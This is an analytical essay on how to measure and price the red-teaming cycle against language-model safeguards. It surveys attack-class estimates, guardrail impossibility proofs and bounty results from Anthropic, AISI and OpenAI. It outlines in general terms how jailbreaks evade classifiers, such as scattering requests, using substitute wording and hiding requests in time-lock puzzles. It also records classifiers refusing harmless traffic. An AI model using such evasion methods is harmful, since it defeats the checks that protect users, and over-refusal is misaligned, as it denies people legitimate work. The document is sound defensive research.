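If a red team has 200 successful attacks and 12 of them are each the only example of their class, the estimated chance that the next success will belong to a new class is 12/200, or 6%. This works because an attack picked at random from the 200 has a 6% chance of being the only one in its class, and if it had arrived last, its class would have been new at the time. The chance for the next success is nearly the same.

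The estimate can also be used to roughly forecast how often attacks will succeed against the repaired model. Suppose the 200 successes came from 4,000 attempts, a success rate of 5%. If the developer completely closes every class seen so far and nothing else changes, only attacks from unseen classes will work, and the success rate should fall to about 5% × 6% = 0.3%.

"Nothing else changes" includes the strong assumption that the attacker chooses his attacks from the same mix as the red team did, and chooses each one independently of the last. An adaptive attacker does neither. Once he notices that role-play no longer works, he tries something else, and all of his successes may then come from the classes that made up 6% of the red team's.

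The estimate can mislead even without an adaptive attacker. If one tester submits 100 more copies of a template that works, the estimate falls from 6% (12/200) to 4% (12/300), although the team has learned nothing. If the developer sorts the original 200 attacks into finer classes and 60 of them are now the only one in their class, the estimate rises to 30%. And a 6% chance of something new could come from one fairly common class or from thousands of rare ones, which would take very different amounts of work to fix.

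### The price of the next find

The effort a developer needs to find those rare weaknesses depends on how the number found grows with more testing. The best measurements come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time spent on nearly 300 open-source programs.

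They found that twice as many machines find the same set of bugs in half the time. To find more bugs in the same time, however, a tester needs to multiply the number of machines for every extra bug, perhaps doubling it each time. The long-tail model behaves the same way. In the table, the red team finds about 18 new weaknesses in rounds 11 to 20 and would need twice as many rounds, 21 to 40, to find another 19.

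To illustrate this, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It then rents 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer. This favours whoever searches first, provided they fix what they find.

The researchers simulated the larger searches by recording when each discovery happened and dividing those times, as if the machine had been faster. This ignores the overhead of coordinating many machines, so real searches would probably take more resources. The pattern also has to end eventually. One of their test sets had 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, and the number of known vulnerabilities found can't rise after the fuzzer has found them all.

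A bigger limit is that the law applies to one fuzzer. An attacker with a different tool may easily find bugs that the developer's tool would almost never reach. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the answer, makes this argument about AI tools for finding bugs. It accepts that bugs are finite in number but claims that the industry is nowhere near finding them all, because each improvement in tools exposes more. It points out that automated tools still find bugs in programs they have analyzed continuously for ten years.

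### Whether patching uses up vulnerabilities

Security researchers have argued for two decades over whether searching for vulnerabilities makes any particular program noticeably safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in existing software. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods. If the rate is constant, finding and patching vulnerabilities has hardly reduced the number left for attackers.

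Rescorla's case also depends on how often different people find the same vulnerability. A vulnerability that only one well-meaning researcher would ever have found does no harm if he keeps quiet, so fixing it protects nobody. A critic replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and had received too little study.

The main evidence against him comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. In 2005, Ozment found signs that its vulnerabilities were running out, which he reported in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. A year later, he and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data in *Milk or Wine*. They still found depletion, but it started later in the system's life and was slower than Ozment had first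 estimated.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Rescorla found only that his data could not rule out a constant rate, and slow depletion is hard to detect. In the long-tail column of the table, the red team would find about 11 weaknesses in rounds 11 to 15 and about 8 in rounds 16 to 20. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so a careful analyst would have to report that the rate might be constant, although it is falling.

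The long tail also suggests that different people will often find the same easy weaknesses but seldom the same hard ones. If so, a red team's early fixes protect against many attackers, while its later fixes protect mainly against those who search as hard as it does. But a weakness that is hard to find at random may be easier for an expert to find. For example, outside researchers discovered the attack that imitates a model's own reasoning at about the same time as OpenAI's GPT-Red did.

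### Where retraining differs from patching

A programmer who fixes a bug usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program alone. The repair can fail or introduce a new bug. Brady and colleagues mention a version of the theory in which only 85% of repairs succeed, and the result is much the same as before, but progress is slower. They also note that developers can rerun automated tests to catch new bugs in areas they have already tested.

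Retraining a language model changes the numbers that produce all of its behaviour, so fixing one weakness can weaken the model's defences against unrelated attacks. For example, CHASE's training in English made a model slightly easier to attack through translation. Rerunning old attacks will reveal some of this damage, but only in the defences that those attacks test.

If repairs regularly create weaknesses, the number left does not fall to zero even in the finite-stock model. Suppose again that the assistant starts with 60 weaknesses and the red team finds half of those present in each round, but that each retraining adds three. The number left after each round is 33, then 19.5, then 12.75, and it eventually settles at six. From then on, the team finds three weaknesses per round and retraining adds three, so the number of finds stays constant while the developer fixes weaknesses that its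 own repairs created.

Retraining can also do better than a software patch. Peng and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on a few examples of a jailbreak strategy can block variants that nobody has tried yet. A single repair may therefore remove many weaknesses at once. The size of both effects has to be measured for each model and training method, and can't be inferred from bug counts in ordinary software.

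A weakness in a language model is also less definite than a bug. The same prompt may fail 999 times and succeed on the thousandth, so a fix that makes it ten times less likely to work reduces the weakness without removing it. This makes weaknesses harder to count, but a prompt that failed in testing still provides information.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that a test was too small to observe. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability that the model assigns to one particular answer. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

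Let *Q*(*n*) be the success probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. It approximates the success rate of the worst prompt among *n*. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the rule

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are positive constants. They estimate these from the ten most successful prompts in the test and then extend the curve to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works 0.03% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1.8% of the time. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 4, so the logarithm halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will work about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once might well have seen no failure.

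The researchers tested the method on several Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

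Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but isn't quite the same as measuring jailbreaks. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

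A developer could use such forecasts after each round to see whether a repair has weakened the worst prompts or only the average ones. But the forecasts share Good-Turing's main assumption that the test prompts come from the same source as later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. They also forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, while a popular model answers billions of requests a day.

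### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

All of these methods leave open the possibility that a model will someday have no weaknesses. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that this can't happen. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev had adapted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. According to NIST, there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

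The theorem itself, in Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is about something narrower. It begins with a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, since an attacker can always make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev then picks a whole number *n* and considers the following statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

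"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*."

For any *n*, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program of length *n* or less outputs, because there are only finitely many such programs and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of this for some particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs the prompt it is about. Storing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits and the rest of the program stays mostly the same, so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n*. It therefore outputs a prompt that the accepted proof was meant to rule out for any program that short. Because of this contradiction, when *n* is large the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

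Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof alone. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. For example, infinitely many prompts contain the letter q, so the theorem applies to them, but a filter that looks for the letter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids them all.

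The conclusion also depends on the premise that no guardrail can correctly decide which prompts are harmful. Vassilev supports this by arguing that a request to explain how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words may not reveal which. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

Two other papers state the missing premise. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The rule about the letter q meets this condition. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deals with rules that don't, such as a ban on programs that would do something dangerous if an agent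 ran them. Because no algorithm can always tell what a program will do, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and in principle a complete list could classify them all. Vassilev has a version of his theorem for this case, but his practical point is that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string that would fit. This does limit defenders, but attackers can't search every string either, and Vassilev acknowledges that his proofs give them no method of finding a string that works. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also states that its result does not show how often guards make errors in practice.

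### Behaviour that keeps some probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an argument that bears more directly on repeated repair. They describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes α smaller. But a prompt changes the weights, because a model that has just read text in the style of P₋ becomes more likely to continue in that style. If each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^β, then after *s* sentences the odds are

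[α / (1 − α)] × e^(β*s*).

Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated in their experiments. The odds in favour of P₋ are then about 1 to 45,000 after one sentence, 1 to 2 after two, and 10,000 to 1 after three. If the developer then makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 0.7 more sentences.

By the theorem, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋, and the length of this prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Some common defences add little to that length. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows the best one, the length guaranteed to be enough rises by less than half a sentence in this example. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because the model's own well-behaved replies make it behave more like P₊ again.

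Splitting a model into two sources assumes little, since anyone can divide a probability distribution this way. The stronger assumptions are that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from that of P₊ however long the text gets. Nobody can extract these sources from a real model to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. When they fed the copy's text to the original chat model, the original began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. The tests covered traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so they don't establish that the same method would extract accurate instructions for a weapon.

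This proof shows how to write the prompt as well as that one exists. But an attacker needs a way to generate text like P₋'s. With an open model, he can train a badly behaved copy, as the researchers did. With a commercial model, he would have to approximate one from outside. The theorem also covers only the model itself. A safeguard classifier might immediately recognise three sentences of openly hostile text, and the attacker would then have to find a version that gets past the classifier and still works on the model.

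Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would be a further concern for the break-fix cycle.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often want a safeguard classifier that uses much less computing power than the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can be enough to defeat a filter on prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for locking a message quickly so that opening it takes a long calculation whose steps can't run in parallel.

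In their construction, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so to stop the attack it would have to reject innocent prompts too.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. Most importantly, it shows only that some vulnerable model exists. Ball and colleagues build one that solves the puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, citing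 a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical.

Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one addresses how much effort an attack takes. For a model built to accept such prompts, writing a harmful one takes about as long as writing an innocent one. To attack an existing commercial model this way, someone would first have to find a code that the model can read, the filter can't, and the model's own safety training doesn't cover. The proof doesn't estimate how long that would take.

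A developer can also use a filter that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The filter could use as much computing power as the model, though this would be more expensive, or it could read the model's internal activity, as Google's probes do. The theorem doesn't rule out either approach, but it doesn't show that either would work. A developer could also filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove that such filters can fail even with more computing power than the model, but only in a setting where the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise. They note that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter on answers is easy to build.

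### A cost equilibrium

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on whether his theorem proves as much as he claims. In NIST's announcement, he says developers should aim for what he calls an economic equilibrium, in which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. To reach and maintain it, developers would need to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

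How much searching this takes depends on which model of repair is closer to the truth. In the long-tail model, the attacker's expected number of successes is about

*k* × (attacker's attempts / developer's attempts).

If *k* is 5 and the developer has made 100,000 attempts and fixed every weakness found, an attacker who makes 20,000 attempts should expect one success. To reduce the expected number of successes to 0.1, the developer would have to make a million attempts. In the finite-stock model, a few more rounds would achieve the same reduction. Both calculations assume that the attacker searches in the same way as the red team. With a better method, each of the attacker's attempts could be as effective as many of the red team's.

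Attackers can also share the work of finding vulnerabilities. Vassilev observes that when hackers find one in a company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system with the same weakness. The developer therefore has to outspend all the attackers combined, not just the richest one.

Vassilev compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources, while Microsoft's red team compares it with what the attacker would gain. By Microsoft's comparison, limiting the damage can discourage attacks as well as help with recovery. If a hijacked agent can't send money or read private files, a successful attack is worth less, so an attacker has reason to give up sooner even if the model is no harder to break.

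## What each round costs attackers, developers and users

Vassilev and Microsoft's red team both judge a defence by the resources needed to attack it. Testers often measure this as the time skilled people take to find their first universal jailbreak. But each repair uses the developer's staff time and computing power, and it can deny legitimate users answers they should have received.

### Time to the first universal jailbreak

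A jailbreak that works on a single question is of little use to someone planning serious harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a novice trying to build a weapon would need detailed and correct answers at most steps, and could not tell which answers were wrong. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best red-teamer in their own test. If a project has ten independent steps, the chance of detailed help with all of them is

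0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak raises the chance at every step at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a similar argument about hacking. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon find the work too expensive.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's experts have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. Recording only whether each system was broken would therefore show no progress, even if newer systems took longer to break.

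Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any minute of work, and needs ten minutes on average for an old model and seven hours for a new one. If he tries for up to 40 hours, he is almost certain to break the old model and has a 99.7% chance of breaking the new one. If he gives up after one hour, his chances are 99.8% for the old model and 13% for the new one. A professional team with a week to work will therefore report that it broke both models, although the new one would stop most people who try for only an hour.

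### Anthropic's classifiers in successive tests

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic put two safeguard classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To train them, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then translated and reworded the examples, and disguised some of them using known jailbreak techniques.

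#### The first bounty programme

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

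The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The true figure may be lower because they calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. The programme paid out $95,000 in total.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that more classifier training would not have fixed. The error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

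The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which no commercial service could accept. The researchers then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted topics and smaller models as classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

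#### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's research post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model over a week.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method borderline universal, because it had to be changed for some questions and required parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The post gives the 0.38-point and 23.7% figures for the improved classifiers, but no separate figures for the system in the challenge.

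The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

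#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, continued to attack a system with the original two-classifier design. Their testers found that an attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in substitute words that a classifier could not recognize as harmful without seeing the question. The testers found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours on average.

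These attacks took time to find, and they also made the model less useful to the attacker, because a model that is decoding and disguising text has less capacity for the task. Without a disguise, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two of the attacks, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

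Cunningham and colleagues responded by changing the design instead of only adding examples of the attacks. They used a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with the question. It was harder to beat but took 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute and selects which conversations to pass on to it. In the final version, a probe on the main model does this first check with almost no extra compute.

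The table shows what testers found at each stage. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Compute (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
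|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The universal jailbreak of the single classifier took 100 hours to find. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours.

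The final design had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single find in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 finds in that many attempts and, if attempts are independent, would have had about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate for either of the two intermediate designs, they would have expected 1.7, so finding only one could easily be chance. The later rounds therefore may not have made the system any harder to break.

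The savings are much clearer. The final classifiers use 3.5% of the compute the original pair used, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of running a model at about 1%. Anthropic also reports 87% fewer refusals than in the 2025 paper, down from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the original design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, refusals fell by about a third.

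### AISI's times, from minutes to hours

AISI's experts found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, so the time they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. They compared two leading models released six months apart and took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

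Xander Davies of AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the underlying times were about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. But the ten minutes were for a public attack that the team already knew, so part of the difference comes from having to develop an attack instead of reusing one. An amateur who found the same attack online could probably break the older model almost as quickly as AISI did, while breaking the newer one would take real skill.

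Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The investment has focused on a few subjects. AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

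Attackers have also improved. Davies said that AISI had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and he expected this to continue. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could sharply reduce the expert time an attack takes, even if developers never weaken a model.

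#### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The round remained incomplete because neither AISI nor anyone else outside OpenAI had verified the final fix.

Over several rounds of testing GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them, apparently without reducing the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

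By the time of the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further red-teaming to produce similar ones. The results show that after several repairs, a skilled team could still find attacks in hours. They don't show whether later rounds were harder for the attackers, because OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds or the time each jailbreak took.

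AISI had more information than a criminal would. It could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's monitoring model, which judges whether an answer is dangerous. It also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to infer all this from refusals and would probably need longer, but the tests did not measure how much longer.

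OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms, which began on June 3 and worked for more than a month. They could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. Many of their testers used what they had learned from attacking earlier OpenAI models, which makes each new model's test harder than the last. OpenAI says it mitigated all of the firms' findings before the release.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested them on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to get past the safeguards over hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With OpenAI's early safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes, none.

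That last figure is a known-attack success rate for a single attack. The search used the equivalent of about 80 years on one graphics processor, yet AISI often found universal jailbreaks within hours. AISI's privileged access explains some of this, but the result also fits earlier evidence that people find attacks that automated programs miss.

### One complete cycle: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, and put strong safeguards around Fable 5 so that everyone could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened after the release.

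Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

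Anthropic then tested how serious the bypass was. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Fable 5's classifiers normally block some of this work because Anthropic sets them, as a precaution, to refuse some requests that are probably harmless but similar to dangerous ones.

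Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish a rate for these false alarms.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

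This cycle includes every step of a round, but the published measurement covers only the attack that started it. The account comes from a company with a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor and the repair successful, which makes its admission that the repair increased false alarms more persuasive.

The 19 days are also a poor measure of how long a repair takes, since they depended on a government order as well as on the engineering. Anthropic noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale that considers four things:

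- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can obtain it.

On such a scale, a bypass that only gets a model to do what weaker models can already do would score low on the first criterion, however often it works.

### Why the hours do not form a series

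It is tempting to put these tests in order of date and look for a trend. The table shows why that would mislead.

| Test | Reported time | Whose time it is | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | About 4,720 hours | All participants together | None |
| Public challenge | About 3,700 hours | All participants together | One |
| Retest of the original design | 27 hours | Average for each one found | Four |
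| Final 2026 design | About 1,736 hours | All testers together | None |
| AISI, older model | About 10 minutes | AISI's team | Found |
| AISI, newer model | Over 7 hours | AISI's team | Found |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | AISI's team | Found |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Often within hours | AISI's team | Found in every round |

The 3,700 hours include the work of everyone who failed, while the 27 hours include only the work behind the successful attacks, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic's classifiers became more than a hundred times weaker. If 100 people each spend 30 hours on a model and one of them succeeds, a developer could accurately report either 30 hours or 3,000.

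A test that ends without a successful attack gives only a lower limit on the time an attack takes. Nobody knows how long the participants in the first bounty would have needed, and they faced a prototype that refused almost half of all traffic. The final 2026 design also withstood every attempt at a universal jailbreak, but over 1,736 hours, fewer than in the public challenge. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the new design is stronger than the one broken in 2025.

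The tests also had different rules and rewards. The first bounty had ten questions and the later ones eight. In the first bounty, participants could collect their reward once they had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had no reason to look for a better attack. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of the public challenge, which may have changed how hard people tried.

AISI's times come from experienced specialists and vary with the subject and with access to the safeguards. The seven hours it reported for one model and the six hours for GPT-5.5 are too similar to support any conclusion, particularly if the team learned new techniques in between. Davies called time a rough metric and said AISI was working on better ones.

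Payments to red-teamers are a poor measure of what an attack costs. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour and the public challenge about $15, but both paid for results, not time. The developer sets the prize for a universal jailbreak, and it would become a market price only if attackers regularly turned it down because they could earn more elsewhere.

As with human red-team rounds, the remedy is to have similar teams attack the old and new versions side by side, with the same questions, access and deadline. Cunningham and colleagues came closest to this, but the versions they tested protected different Claude models, and they changed the payments and questions between some of the tests.

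### Counting compute instead of attempts

Automated attacks are easier to compare, because a researcher can count every calculation they require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting this count instead of the success rate after a fixed number of attempts. If one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, attacks on both have a 100% success rate after ten attempts, although the second model took far more work to break. The approach comes from cryptography, where a system's work factor is the amount of computation needed to break it.

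Running a language model on *L* tokens takes about

2 × *N* × *L*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters. A 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations that an attack uses, including those of any model that helps to write it. They then plot the share of requests broken against the average number of operations spent per request.

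The table shows how much computation per request, in trillions of operations, three attacks needed to get small open models to comply with half of a set of 200 requests. The first attack disguises a request with ready-made templates. The second, PAIR, rewrites a prompt after each refusal. The third, gradient search, uses the model's internal calculations to choose text that makes a refusal less likely.

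| Model | Templates | PAIR | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same model with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while templates took less than three times as much. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the smaller increase matters more. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes about 15 times as many operations whether or not the model resists better.

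Extra safety training somewhat increased the compute needed to attack Qwen3 with templates or PAIR. But gradient search, which had broken fewer than half of the requests before the training, broke at least half afterward. The compute needed for a template attack on the retrained model varied about fivefold between types of harm and was lowest for cybercrime. In another family of models, Tulu 3, later training roughly halved the compute needed for a template attack, from 52.4 trillion operations to 25.7 trillion. Developers could use such measurements to catch fixes that make one attack harder but another easier.

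The researchers acknowledge that their method allowed at most ten attempts per request, relied on an automatic judge, and did not include adaptive attacks. On one graphics processor, a full run of 200 requests took at most an hour with templates or PAIR and three to ten hours with gradient search. Even the slowest run averaged only about three minutes per request, and ten times that would deter few attackers.

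Compute-aware evaluation therefore solves only part of the problem with the hours in the previous table. It measures automated attacks on one scale but leaves out the expert's time, which was probably the main expense in AISI's tests. To compare a specialist with a program, researchers would have to price both labour and computing.

### Who pays for each repair

By a rough estimate, developers can spend far more than attackers. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, a jailbreak that took ten minutes cost about $17 and one that takes seven hours costs $700. If a GPU-hour costs a dollar, OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 cost about $700,000, not counting staff or outside firms. Both prices are assumptions, but the gap would still be large if either were a few times higher or lower.

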